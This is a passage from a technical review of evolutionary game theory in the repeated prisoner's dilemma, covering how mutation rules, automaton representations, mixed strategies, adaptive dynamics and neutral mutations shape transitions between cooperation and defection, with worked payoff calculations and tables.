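How much the mutation rates need to differ depends heavily on the strength of selection, β. For TFT and ALLD, the per-round payoffs in the donation game are a = 2, b = −0.1, c = 0.3 and d = 0. With 100 players and β = 0.01, ALLD becomes more common than TFT if mutations from TFT to ALLD are about 2.2 times as frequent as mutations in the other direction. At β = 0.1, they need to be about 2,400 times as frequent. So moderate differences in mutation rates matter between these two strategies only when selection is weak. The one-digit rule has a larger effect because it rules out some direct mutations, so the population has to go through other strategies.

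The results therefore depend on which strategies get which codes. Changing the order of the digits, or letting 0 stand for defection, leaves every strategy with the same neighbours, so the results stay the same. Exchanging the codes of two strategies can change which strategy becomes most common. García and Traulsen report that if STFT and NALLD trade places, SALLC becomes the most common strategy under strong selection because it then dominates all its neighbours. This explanation doesn't fit their definitions of the strategies, because NALLD would be one of SALLC's neighbours and earns 26 against SALLC players, who earn only 18 from one another.

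If STFT instead gets the code 100 and SALLC gets 101, the neighbours of ALLD are NALLD, SALLC and reverse STFT. Each of these earns less than ALLD whatever its share of the population, so ALLD no longer has a neutral mutation leading away from it. This makes defection a strict local peak, although the payoffs have not changed.

### Finite automata and silent mutations

A fixed list of eight strategies leaves out every strategy that needs a longer memory. García and van Veelen instead let finite automata evolve. A finite automaton is a set of states. Each state specifies a move to play and which state comes next if the other player cooperates or defects. Automata of unlimited size can approximate any pure strategy as closely as desired.

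We can write each state as [move, next state after the opponent plays C, next state after the opponent plays D] and number the states from 0, where play begins. The simplest form of ALLD is the single state [D, 0, 0], which defects and returns to itself whatever the opponent does. TFT needs two states, [C, 0, 1] and [D, 0, 1]. It goes to state 0, which cooperates, after the opponent cooperates, and to state 1, which defects, after the opponent defects.

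A mutation in García and van Veelen's simulations adds a state, deletes a state, changes the move in a state or redirects a transition. A sequence of these changes can turn any automaton into any other, so mutation can eventually produce any strategy in the set. But the probability of producing a given mutant depends on the automata already in the population.

Many different automata behave identically. Every automaton whose states all defect plays ALLD, however many states it has and however they are connected. Yet these versions of ALLD have different neighbours:

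| Version of ALLD | After changing the move in state 0 | After changing the move in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| [D, 0, 0] | ALLC | (no such state) |
| [D, 0, 1], [D, 0, 1] | TFT | reverse STFT |
| [D, 1, 0], [D, 1, 0] | reverse TFT | STFT |

A population can therefore move towards TFT without any change in behaviour. Suppose one mutation adds the state [D, 0, 1] to the automaton [D, 0, 0], and another redirects state 0's transition after defection to the new state. The automaton still plays ALLD against every opponent, but one more mutation, which changes the move in state 0 from D to C, turns it into TFT. STFT, by contrast, is neutral among defectors but behaves differently from ALLD when it meets a cooperator.

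Redundancy also has disadvantages. Many mutations have no effect, and a strategy that needs a particular arrangement of states can be rare even when every automaton is equally likely. With exactly two states there are 64 automata, of which 20 play ALLD, 20 play ALLC and only one plays TFT. A random automaton therefore has about a 1.6% chance of playing TFT, compared with 12.5% for a random three-digit code.

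Automata also tend to grow in such simulations, because extra states often do no harm. Computer scientists call this growth bloat. García and van Veelen chose the probabilities of adding and deleting states so that sizes would stabilise, mainly to keep the simulations fast. This choice may also affect the search for new strategies, because spare states affect which strategies are one mutation away.

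### Ashlock's experiments with representations

A strategy's representation is the form in which a program stores it. Ashlock, Kim and Leahy varied the representation while evolving players for the repeated prisoner's dilemma (*Understanding representational sensitivity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with fingerprints*, 2006). They used automata written out state by state, automata built from evolved instructions, neural networks, lookup tables, Markov chains, lists of conditional instructions and several ways of storing logical formulas. Cooperation ranged from 0% to over 90% depending on the representation.

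Two different programs can play the same way, so Ashlock and colleagues compared the more complex players by their "fingerprints", mathematical signatures that depend on how a strategy plays and not on how the computer stores it. They concluded that the choice of representation dominates how the evolved players behave.

This enormous range doesn't measure the effect of mutation alone, because a new representation can also change which strategies are possible and how common each one is at the start, as the count of two-state automata shows. Wendy Ashlock (2007), in *Why Some Representations Are More Cooperative Than Others For Prisoner's Dilemma*, found such differences among lookup tables, automata and neural networks. She divided the space of strategies into regions according to which of 12 reference strategies was closest. The random starting populations were spread over these regions in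 significantly different ways depending on the representation, and the evolved populations favoured different regions.

Ashlock and Kim (2005) made a narrower comparison, because all the players were automata. In one version, evolution acts on the automaton directly. In the other, it acts on a set of instructions for building the automaton, so one small change can alter the automaton in several places. Evolving the instructions led to a statistically significant drop in cooperation.

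*Evolution of Strategies with Different Representation Schemes* (Ishibuchi, Ohyanagi and Nojima, 2011) provides better evidence on the effect of variation itself. It compares two ways of storing the eight strategies that García and Traulsen also used. One version stored each strategy as three bits. The other stored it as three numbers between 0 and 1, which the program rounded to 0 or 1 before play. Both versions allowed the same behaviour, and random starting populations had the same expected mix of strategies.

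The 121 players occupied an 11-by-11 grid whose opposite edges were joined. Each played 100 rounds against each of five opponents from its neighbourhood, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each run lasted 1,000 generations, with new strategies made by combining two parents and occasionally mutating the result. Ishibuchi and colleagues tried 49 combinations of neighbourhood sizes for choosing opponents and parents, with 1,000 runs of each.

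Bits led to higher average payoffs, which in this game means more cooperation. The researchers ranked the 49 differences between the two versions by size. The ranks of the differences in favour of bits added up to 1,188, and those in favour of rounded numbers to 37 (p < 0.0001).

This experiment kept the available strategies the same but changed several aspects of how new ones are created. Flipping a bit always changes the strategy, but replacing a number with a random one changes its rounded value only half the time, so mutations affected behaviour half as often in the second version. Combining parents also worked differently. Parents with the same bit always pass it on, whereas parents with the numbers 0.1 and 0.49, which both round to 0, could have a child with any number up to about 0.59, which may round to 1. The experiment shows that how new strategies are created affects cooperation,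 but it cannot separate the effect of neighbourhoods from that of mutation rates.

### What could justify a choice of neighbours

If the mutation rule matters this much, a modeller could obtain more or less cooperation by choosing a convenient one. García and Traulsen defend the one-digit rule by arguing that it follows naturally from writing strategies in binary. That is a reason to prefer it to an arbitrary list of permitted jumps, but there is more than one natural binary code, and the distances between strategies depend on which is used. In the five-entry code introduced earlier, ALLD and TFT are three changes apart instead of two, and ALLD and STFT are two apart instead of one. The longer code has separate entries for the reply to cooperation after one's own cooperation and after one's own defection, so changing that reply in both cases takes two mutations.

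Uniform mutation also makes a strong assumption, that a player who always defects is as likely to start cooperating unconditionally as to change a single reply. García and Traulsen call this approach "model-less" because it makes that assumption implicitly.

For proteins, chemistry provides a better answer. In 1970, Maynard Smith described a space of proteins in which two are neighbours if they differ in one amino acid. But a strategy is behaviour, and biologists mostly don't know how genes produce it. To justify on genetic grounds which strategies count as neighbours, they would need to measure how often new mutations change each behaviour into each of the others. A single mutation might change a first move and both replies at once, for example by making an animal generally more aggressive.

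When strategies spread by imitation, mutation represents copying errors and deliberate experiments. García and Traulsen suggest that people may prefer to try strategies that are easy to carry out, low-risk or similar to what they already do. Researchers could test this by asking people for complete strategies several times during an experiment and recording what they switch to when they aren't copying someone else. Knowing how often people experiment isn't enough to describe mutation fully. With eight strategies, a complete description needs 56 probabilities, seven for each strategy, because the eight probabilities of keeping a strategy or switching to each of the others must add up to one.

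A plausible assumption about learning can change the result considerably. García and Traulsen also studied a public goods game in which players may contribute to a common pot, keep their money but still share in the proceeds, or stay out for a fixed payoff. Some contributors also pay to punish those who don't contribute. Under uniform mutation and strong selection, the punishers prevailed. When players who stayed out were slower to try joining, staying out could become the most common choice, depending on the population size. Caution about a risky game would make players slower to join, but the model doesn't measure how cautious people are.

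Without such measurements, a modeller can try several mutation rules and see which results hold under all of them. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) does this for ALLC, ALLD and TFT and finds cycles of cooperation and defection under a variety of mutation structures. But with only three strategies, the model has few places where a missing intermediate could stop evolution from reaching another strategy.

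García and van Veelen argue that cycles are unavoidable however sophisticated the strategies are, because the right sequence of mutants can displace any of them. They conclude that how players explore new strategies affects the level of cooperation more than how sophisticated those strategies are. Their proof supports the claim about cycles, but the claim about cooperation rests on comparisons like García and Traulsen's, which show that the mutation rule can matter a great deal but don't compare its effect with that of more sophisticated strategies.

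The choice of likely mutants also matters when strategies consist of probabilities. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that cooperation can rise considerably if most mutants have probabilities close to 0 or 1. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) finds that such mutants help evolution find cooperative equilibria.

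## Mixed strategies and small changes in probability

The eight strategies on García and Traulsen's cube never randomise, so every mutation reverses at least one move. But a player could cooperate with a probability of 0.3 after the other player defects, and a mutation could raise this to 0.31. Strategies then form a continuous space that a population can move through in small steps. This makes evolution easier only if payoffs rise along the way.

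### Three ways to mix

A 50:50 mixture of ALLC and ALLD can mean three things. Each player can toss a coin once before the game and use the chosen strategy throughout. Each player can toss a coin again in every round. Or the population can be mixed, with half the players always using ALLC and the other half always using ALLD.

In a large population where players meet at random, mixing strategies before play gives the same average payoffs as a mixed population. If every player chooses TFT with probability x before the repeated game starts, and ALLD otherwise, each player faces TFT with probability x, just as when a share x of the population always uses TFT. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, TFT averages 20x − (1 − x) in both cases and ALLD averages 3x, so TFT earns more when x > 1/18.

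Mixing before play lets a population move from ALLD to TFT gradually, but it doesn't remove the fitness valley. If a mutant uses TFT with probability y and everyone else uses it with probability x, the mutant's average payoff is y(21x − 1) + (1 − y)3x. Increasing y changes this payoff by 18x − 1 times the increase. When x is below 1/18, even a tiny increase in y lowers the mutant's payoff.

The equivalence breaks down if players tend to meet copies of themselves. Suppose each player meets a copy half the time and a random member of the population otherwise. If half the players always use TFT and half always use ALLD, a TFT player faces TFT three times in four, and the average payoff across the population is 7.75. If every player instead picks TFT or ALLD with equal probability before play, two copies still choose independently, so a TFT player faces TFT only half the time and the average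 is 5.5. This can happen when players mostly meet neighbours or members of their own group. Allen, Nowak and Dieckmann (2013) note in *Adaptive dynamics with interaction structure* that such structure can favour cooperative behaviour that loses when everyone meets at random. The two cases also differ slightly in a small population, because players don't play against themselves.

Choosing at random in every round has different effects from choosing once before play, because the other player responds to each move. In a very long game against WSLS, ALLC earns 2 per round and ALLD earns 1.5, so a player who tosses a coin before play to choose between them averages 1.75. A player who tosses a coin in every round averages only 1. WSLS cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Against random moves, the two players match half the time, so each cooperates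 in half the rounds.

### Payoffs when players randomise in every round

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, p = (pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD). The first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the other player's. TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0) and WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1). From here on, games last forever and payoffs are averages per round. The first move then doesn't affect payoffs if all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

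LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, treat a game between strategies p and q as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The states are the four possible outcomes of a round, with the p player's move first. Because the players choose independently, the probability of each new outcome is a product:

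| Last outcome | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | pCC·qCC | pCC(1−qCC) | (1−pCC)qCC | (1−pCC)(1−qCC) |
| CD | pCD·qDC | pCD(1−qDC) | (1−pCD)qDC | (1−pCD)(1−qDC) |
| DC | pDC·qCD | pDC(1−qCD) | (1−pDC)qCD | (1−pDC)(1−qCD) |
| DD | pDD·qDD | pDD(1−qDD) | (1−pDD)qDD | (1−pDD)(1−qDD) |

The letters change places for the q player, who sees the outcome CD as DC. In the long run, each outcome makes up a fixed share of the rounds. The four shares add up to one, and applying the table to them leaves them unchanged. For example,

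vCC = vCC·pCC·qCC + vCD·pCD·qDC + vDC·pDC·qCD + vDD·pDD·qDD.

The p player's average payoff is then

A(p, q) = R·vCC + S·vCD + T·vDC + P·vDD.

For example, suppose two WSLS players each make the wrong move one time in a hundred, which turns their strategy into (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.99). Solving the equations gives mutual cooperation in 96.1% of rounds, mutual defection in 2%, and each of the other outcomes in 1%. Each player averages 1.94, close to the 2 they would earn without mistakes. Two TFT players who make mistakes at the same rate cooperate only half the time and average 1.

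### The selection gradient near ALLD and near TFT

Adaptive dynamics, which Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1990, assumes that everyone plays the same strategy p and that mutants play a slightly different strategy p′. A mutant earns A(p′, p). The selection gradient consists of the four slopes of this payoff at p′ = p, one for each probability in p′. The method assumes that the population moves along this gradient, the direction in which a mutant's payoff rises fastest.

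The calculation is simplest for reactive strategies, which have only two probabilities: pC after the other player cooperates and pD after the other player defects. Let r = pC − pD. If a mutant cooperates in a share s of its rounds against reactive residents, they cooperate in a share pD + rs of theirs. The mutant's average payoff is

b(pD + rs) − cs = b·pD + (br − c)s.

Each act of cooperation lowers the mutant's payoff by c and raises its probability of getting b in the next round by r. Cooperating more therefore increases the mutant's payoff exactly when r > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the residents' probability of cooperating after cooperation must exceed their probability of cooperating after defection by more than 1/3.

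To get the selection gradient, one can add the two parts that Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, calculate separately. The slope is k·pD for pC and k(1 − pC) for pD, where

k = (br − c) / [(1 − r)(1 − r²)].

The table follows five populations, using b = 3 and c = 1.

| Start (pC, pD) | Cooperation at start | Slope for pC | Slope for pD | End (pC, pD) | Cooperation at end |
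|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.01), near ALLD | 1% | −0.01 | −0.87 | (0.05, 0) | 0% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | −0.50 | −0.50 | (0.29, 0) | 0% |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 17% | 0.04 | 0.20 | (0.53, 0.20) | 29% |
| (0.6, 0.2) | 33% | 0.08 | 0.16 | (1, 0.45) | 100% |
| (0.95, 0.05), near TFT | 50% | 4.47 | 4.47 | (1, 0.07) | 100% |

Near ALLD, selection strongly opposes increases in pD, because a player who cooperates with a defector loses c and gets almost nothing in return. Selection hardly affects pC, because the residents rarely cooperate and so the reply to cooperation seldom matters. Near TFT, the slopes for pC and pD are both positive and much steeper. The population becomes a little more forgiving and ends up cooperating in every round. Populations starting at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.05) both cooperate half the time at first, but they move in opposite directions because only the second rewards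 cooperation.

The two parts of the gradient help explain the difference. The first comes from the players' combined payoff and favours cooperation, while the second comes from the difference between their payoffs and favours defection. Near ALLD, they contribute about 1.1 and −2.0 to k. Near TFT, they contribute 100 and −10.5, because a mutant's extra cooperation sets off a long series of cooperative replies that benefits both players.

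Balabanova and colleagues also show that a population's squared distance from TFT, (1 − pC)² + pD², stays constant as the population evolves. Populations therefore move along circles around TFT and never reach it. With b = 3 and c = 1, every population that starts within about 0.47 of TFT becomes fully cooperative. For comparison, ALLD is at a distance of 1 from TFT.

The population that starts at (0.5, 0.1) stops in between, at a point where r = c/b. The formula for a mutant's payoff then reduces to b·pD, so every mutant earns the same payoff, however often it cooperates. A strategy that gives every opponent the same payoff is called an equalizer.

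### Where small mutations lead

In *The Evolvability of Cooperation under Local and Non-Local Mutations*, Stewart and Plotkin (2015) studied where evolution leads when players can use any memory-one strategy. In their model, each member of a finite population plays an endless game with every other member and occasionally makes mistakes. They first looked inside the strategy space, where all four probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, for strategies with a selection gradient of zero. Apart from a special case with only two players, they found only equalizers, which they classify as unstable. Everywhere else inside the space, some small change raises a mutant's payoff, so the population keeps moving until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

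They found that the stable strategies on the boundary belong to three classes. The last column gives the payoff per round in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| Class | Defining probabilities | What two such players do | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-cooperators | pCC = 1 | Both cooperate in every round | 2 |
| Self-defectors | pDD = 0 | Both defect in every round | 0 |
| Self-alternators | pCD = 0, pDC = 1 | They take turns cooperating | 1 |

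Only some members of each class are stable. TFT fits all three definitions, but Stewart and Plotkin found that strategies with both pCC = 1 and pDD = 0 are always unstable. Self-cooperators always cooperate with each other, so a small change in strategy affects payoffs only if it lowers pCC. If a mutant that occasionally defects earns less than the residents, the strategy is locally robust, meaning no small mutation can invade it. A globally robust strategy also resists large mutations.

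The strategy (1, 0.6, 0.5, 1) is locally but not globally robust when b = 3 and c = 1. A mutant that defects once and otherwise plays like the residents gains a point in that round, but has a net loss of about 0.58 points by the time both players cooperate again. However, residents cooperate with an ALLD player in 71% of rounds, so ALLD averages 2.14 points per round, more than the 2 that residents earn with one another. LaPorte and colleagues derived the exact condition for local stability and confirmed that it is weaker than the condition for a Nash equilibrium. With these payoffs, a self-cooperator is a Nash equilibrium if pDD ≤ 2(1 − pCD) and pDC ≤ 3(1 − pCD).

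Stewart and Plotkin measured the size of each stable class by the probability that a random member is robust. Their text says that self-defectors are more often robust against small mutations than against larger ones, but the caption of the figure with these results says the opposite. The text must be right, because a strategy that resists all mutations also resists the small ones.

To find out how often evolution reaches each class, Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations from a million random starting strategies and compared three kinds of mutation:

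- A local mutation raised or lowered one probability by 0.001.
- A non-local mutation replaced one probability with a random number between 0 and 1.
- A global mutation replaced all four.

The payoffs came from a two-player public goods game in which a player earned b − c when both cooperated, b/2 − c when cooperating alone, b/2 when defecting alone and 0 when both defected. Selection was strong, and each run ended when the population came within 0.001 of a robust class.

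Populations reached robust self-defectors more often, and robust self-cooperators less often, with local mutations than with non-local ones. For intermediate ratios of benefit to cost, populations with local mutations also had a substantial chance of becoming self-alternators, which hardly ever happened with non-local or global mutations. In this game, players who take turns cooperating earn half as much as players who both cooperate, so small steps can also lead to an only moderately good outcome.

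These runs don't show how a population escapes from defection, because a random strategy cooperates half the time on average. Stewart and Plotkin tested this separately by starting populations at ALLD, with b = 1.5 and c = 1. Such a population can drift, without any change in behaviour, to a self-defecting strategy that is no longer robust, and cooperation can then spread. Self-cooperators can lose their robustness in the same way. The population switched rapidly between classes when mutations were non-local, but it switched only once between self-defection and self-cooperation in ten million local mutations.

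They conclude that cooperation is harder to evolve with local mutations but lasts longer once it has evolved. Small steps also prolong defection, so this longer duration isn't unique to cooperation. A population needs about (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000 successful mutations to move a probability by 0.1 in random steps of 0.001, while a single non-local mutation can move it that far.

Stewart and Plotkin also let evolution change how much players invest when they cooperate. Investing x has a cost of c₀x, and the benefit rises with the total investment along an S-shaped curve. Self-cooperators end up at the point where a little more investment would add as much cost as benefit. Self-alternators reach the same total, but only one of them cooperates at a time, so that player invests twice as much as each self-cooperator. These changes can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a different game. For instance,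 self-cooperators can end up in a stag hunt, where exploiting a cooperator gives a lower payoff than cooperating with one, and self-alternators in a snowdrift game. This doesn't help self-defectors, because they never invest, so selection can't act on how much they would invest if they cooperated.

### Stopping points, detours and longer memories

LaPorte and colleagues followed adaptive dynamics from 6,561 evenly spaced starting strategies in the donation game with c/b = 0.1, where a cooperator gives up only a tenth of what the other player gains.

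| Where the population ended | Starting points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation (pCC = 1) | 1,835 | 28% |
| Full defection (pDD = 0) | 1,375 | 21% |
| Elsewhere on the boundary | 2,964 | 45% |
| At an equalizer | 387 | 6% |

The large third group makes these results hard to compare with Stewart and Plotkin's. LaPorte and colleagues stopped each calculation as soon as any probability reached 0 or 1, although the other probabilities could still evolve in a real population. The results for the starting points are clearer. Selection initially increased cooperation at only 1,876 of the 6,561 points, even though cooperation cost only a tenth of the benefit.

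LaPorte and colleagues proved that all resting points inside the space are equalizers. Some of these attract nearby populations, whereas Stewart and Plotkin call equalizers unstable. Random drift in finite populations helps to reconcile the two findings. Once everyone plays an equalizer, every mutant earns the same as the residents, so chance can carry the population away. Adaptive dynamics leaves out this drift, so in that model a population that reaches an attracting equalizer stays there.

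Under adaptive dynamics, cooperation among reactive strategies always either rises steadily or falls steadily. LaPorte and colleagues found that it can change direction among counting strategies, which respond only to how many of the two players cooperated in the previous round and not to which ones did. In one case, where the probabilities of cooperating were 0.6 after two cooperators, 0.5 after one and 0 after none, cooperation rose from zero, fell, and then rose to 100%. In another, it oscillated and settled at an intermediate level. Among counting strategies, a fall in cooperation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the population will end up defecting.

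The donation game also has a symmetry between cooperation and defection. Reversing the sign of every payoff, adding a constant and swapping the two moves gives the original game again. Reversing the sign of the payoffs also reverses the direction of evolution, so every path has a mirror image in which the moves are swapped and time runs backwards. For example, if cooperation rises from 10% to 60% on one path, it rises from 40% to 90% on the mirror image.

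Because of this symmetry, every strictly stable self-cooperator corresponds to an unstable self-defector. Among reactive strategies with b = 3 and c = 1, self-cooperators are stable if pD < 2/3 and self-defectors if pC < 1/3. The lengths of these two ranges add up to one, and they still do if b or c changes. Lowering c therefore enlarges the stable range for self-cooperators by exactly as much as it shrinks the one for self-defectors.

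Balabanova and colleagues proved that the symmetry holds for any length of memory. A strategy that responds to the last N rounds has 2²ᴺ probabilities, or 4 for one round, 16 for two and 64 for three. A longer memory gives the population many more directions to move in, but stable cooperation is still linked to unstable defection. The proof doesn't show how many starting points lead to cooperation.

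Taking turns to move can restrict evolution further. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, studied games in which one player moves first in every round and the other responds. In the simplest version, each player remembers the last two moves, so a strategy again has four probabilities. They found two quantities that never change under adaptive dynamics, whatever the payoffs. Small mutations in the direction of the gradient therefore keep the population on a two-dimensional surface within the four-dimensional space, and the starting point determines which surface. They conjecture that the difference between alternating and simultaneous games shrinks as memory gets longer.

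### Larger jumps and pure strategies

Adaptive dynamics allows only tiny mutations and leaves out chance. Lorens Imhof and Martin Nowak changed both assumptions in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Direct Reciprocity*. Their method draws a mutant from a chosen distribution, calculates its fixation probability in a finite population, and lets it take over with that probability. The distribution can cover the whole strategy space instead of only strategies near the resident. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* compares the whole-space version to John Kingman's "house of cards" model, in which a mutant's fitness doesn't depend on its parent's.

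Imhof and Nowak applied the method to reactive strategies and tested the importance of particular strategies by removing them. They found that TFT helps cooperation emerge, but only weakly. ALLC has a stronger opposite effect because it helps defection return.

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* uses this method and a grid of possible probabilities to find out when randomising helps. It compares reactive and memory-one strategies, each with and without randomising, in populations of 100. Players make mistakes 1% of the time.

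If players can't randomise, the only reactive strategies are ALLD, ALLC, TFT and reverse TFT. These can't sustain cooperation, because ALLC invades TFT and ALLD then invades ALLC. In one example, the population spent 61.9% of its time at ALLD. Randomising allows generous strategies, which always reward cooperation and sometimes forgive defection. When cooperating lowers a player's own payoff only slightly, these strategies resist defectors and raise the level of cooperation. When it lowers the payoff a lot, generous strategies take longer to appear and are easier to displace. Pure strategies then do slightly better, because only three mutants are possible in a population of defectors, so TFT soon appears.

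For memory-one strategies, randomising no longer raises cooperation when players give up little to cooperate. If only the 16 pure strategies are allowed and selection is strong, the population can spend almost 100% of its time at WSLS. When players can randomise, mutants close to WSLS are only slightly worse than it and sometimes replace it, and some of them are easier for ALLD to invade than WSLS is. Many of the strategies that replace WSLS have the form (1, 0, 0, x) with x below 1, and they recover more slowly from mistakes. After both have defected, two WSLS players cooperate again in the next round, but two players with x = 0.5 need six rounds on average, and two with x = 0.1 need 118.

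A lower x also helps the strategy resist ALLD. Against (1, 0, 0, x), ALLD averages bx/(1 + x), which is less than b − c if x is small enough. WSLS, with x = 1, resists ALLD only when b is at least 2c. When b is less than 2c, randomising can therefore help by allowing players to be less forgiving than WSLS. How much it helps depends on how often mutation produces such strategies, whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1.

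A vulnerable strategy can last because the space of randomising strategies is so large that mutants able to invade it rarely occur. For example, (0, 1, 0, 0) cooperates only after it has cooperated and the other player has defected. Two players using it earn about a quarter of the payoff for mutual cooperation. ALLD could invade, but a random draw almost never produces exactly ALLD, and nearly all other mutants do no better against (0, 1, 0, 0) than they would against defectors. At intermediate costs, weak selection favours this strategy more than any other.

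Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) give more direct evidence for this in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*. They added a third move to the donation game, a moderate form of cooperation with a smaller cost and a smaller benefit. They grouped the equilibria by which moves the players use with one another and ran the simulation for 100 million mutations.

When full cooperation brought a benefit of 3.5 at a cost of 1, equilibria with full cooperation resisted invasion about as well as those with moderate cooperation. They were much more common, though, because random mutation was more likely to produce a strategy that met their conditions. Equalizers remained rare because mutants invaded them more often than any other group, even though they can have up to four freely adjustable probabilities, like the equilibria that use only one move.

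These methods assume that mutations are rare. When mutations are more frequent, several strategies are present at once, and *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that this variety can destabilise a population of defectors.

### How small steps slow the escape from defection

With reactive strategies and the usual payoffs of b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating raises a player's payoff once r exceeds 1/3. Selection keeps pD at zero in a population of defectors, so pC must rise from 0 to more than 1/3 by chance. If pC changes in steps of 0.001, this takes about 110,000 successful mutations on average. In a population of 100, only one neutral mutant in a hundred takes over, so the population needs about 11 million mutations of pC.

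If each mutation instead replaces pC with a random number between 0 and 1, two-thirds of mutations put it above 1/3. The route is also short with pure strategies, because a single neutral change turns ALLD into STFT, and selection then favours a mutation from STFT to TFT.

So randomising doesn't by itself help a population leave defection, and it makes leaving much harder if mutations are small. It helps later, because once pC is high enough, selection raises pD as well, and a population close enough to TFT can reach full cooperation through a series of small improvements. With only pure reactive strategies, by contrast, TFT players can become more forgiving only by switching to ALLC, which lets defectors back in.

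## Neutral mutations as a route between defection and cooperation

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a lone defector among TFT players earns less than they do, and so does a lone TFT player among defectors. Yet simulated populations keep moving between cooperation and defection, often through a third strategy, a neutral mutant, which earns exactly as much as the residents. Its share of the population changes only by chance, but if it becomes common, a strategy that previously earned less than the residents may earn more and spread, which game theorists call an indirect invasion.

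### From tit for tat to defection

In a population of TFT players, ALLC is a neutral mutant, because selection can't act on its failure to punish while nobody defects.

Suppose ALLC has drifted to a share y of the population. A defector earns 30 from each ALLC player and 3 from each TFT player, an average of 3 + 27y. This exceeds the residents' 20 when y is above 17/27, or 63%. In general, ALLD can invade once the ALLC share exceeds 1 − c/(δb).

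Defectors can invade at that point, but they may not take over. An ALLC player loses 10 points in a game with a defector, while a TFT player loses only 1, so the spread of defectors reduces ALLC much faster than TFT. In a large population where only selection acts, TFT's share grows whenever some players defect and that share is above 1/18, regardless of how many of the others play ALLC or ALLD. For example, if a few defectors enter a population of 80% ALLC and 20% TFT, their share rises to about 30% and then falls to zero, leaving 31% ALLC. Defection takes over permanently only if ALLC has drifted above 17/18 (94%). Cooperation is less secure in a small population, because chance may remove the last TFT players while defectors are present.

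Defection can also have a harder time replacing cooperation if players can leave their partners. *Repeated games with partner choice* examines indirect invasions in this setting. When the residents stay with each other and leave defectors, defectors looking for a partner mostly find each other. Defection then takes over from a smaller range of starting populations.

### From defection to cooperation

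In a population of defectors, STFT is a neutral mutant, because no one offers the cooperation that it would return.

A TFT player who meets an STFT player cooperates in the first round, and the two then take turns cooperating. The TFT player's expected total is

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²) = 8.95.

If a share s of the population plays STFT and the rest play ALLD, a lone TFT player earns 8.95s − (1 − s) on average, while the residents earn 0 from one another. TFT earns more than the residents when s exceeds 1/9.95, or about 10%.

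TFT also beats STFT. A lone TFT player among STFT players earns (δb − c)/(1 − δ²), which is positive exactly when δb > c. Once TFT is common, TFT players earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) against each other, while an STFT player earns (b − δc)/(1 − δ²) against a TFT player. The TFT players earn more under the same condition. At δ = 0.9, they earn 20 each and the STFT player earns 11.05.

STFT players earn more than ALLD players as soon as there is any TFT, so ALLD's share falls and TFT's position keeps improving. In a large population, TFT therefore takes over once it has begun to spread, without an outbreak and recovery.

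The next table shows how the required shares depend on the length of the game, again with b = 3 and c = 1.

| δ | STFT share at which TFT can invade ALLD | ALLC share at which ALLD can invade TFT | ALLC share at which ALLD takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 26% | 56% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 63% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 66% | 99.5% |

Longer games make the route up easier and the route down harder.

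In the Moran process, a single neutral mutant has a 1/k chance of reaching k copies before it dies out. This is because the number of copies is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, so its expected value stays at 1, and the number must eventually reach either 0 or k. In a population of 100, a single STFT mutant therefore drifts to 10% about one time in ten, and a single ALLC mutant among TFT players reaches 63% one time in 63.

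But the next mutant has to arrive while the neutral one is still common. If mutations are very rare, the neutral mutant will usually have vanished or taken over before the next mutant arrives. The table below gives fixation probabilities for that case, with 100 players, payoffs averaged per round and a selection intensity of β = 1.

| Residents | Mutant | Chance of fixation |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | STFT | 1% |
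| STFT | TFT | 59% |
| TFT | ALLC | 1% |
| ALLC | ALLD | 64% |
| ALLD | TFT | 4.7% |
| TFT | ALLD | practically zero |

Both indirect routes have one slow, neutral step and one fast step. A direct jump from TFT to ALLD is practically impossible, so the route from cooperation to defection has to go through ALLC. A direct jump from ALLD to TFT is possible in a population this small, if mutation can produce TFT in one step. With 1,000 players, a TFT mutant's chance of taking over falls to about 0.1%, the same as a neutral mutant's. With 10,000 players, it is practically zero, while a neutral mutant still has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

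Strategies other than TFT can also follow STFT. In their example of the route from defection to cooperation, García and van Veelen use a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player. It and STFT both cooperate from the second round onwards, so at δ = 0.9 it earns 17 against STFT, compared with TFT's 8.95. It also loses more to defectors, 1.9 instead of 1. The larger gain and larger loss offset each other, so it needs the same share of STFT players as TFT does to spread. Unlike TFT, it doesn't eliminate STFT, because STFT earns 21 against it while two players of the new strategy earn 20 each. The two strategies settle into a mixture with about 6% STFT.

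### Why every equilibrium has a way out

Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 1984 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategy. For pure strategies, this is because two players with the same strategy always produce the same sequence of moves. A mutant that would respond differently only to some other sequence behaves exactly like the residents, so it ties with them on both of Maynard Smith and Price's comparisons.

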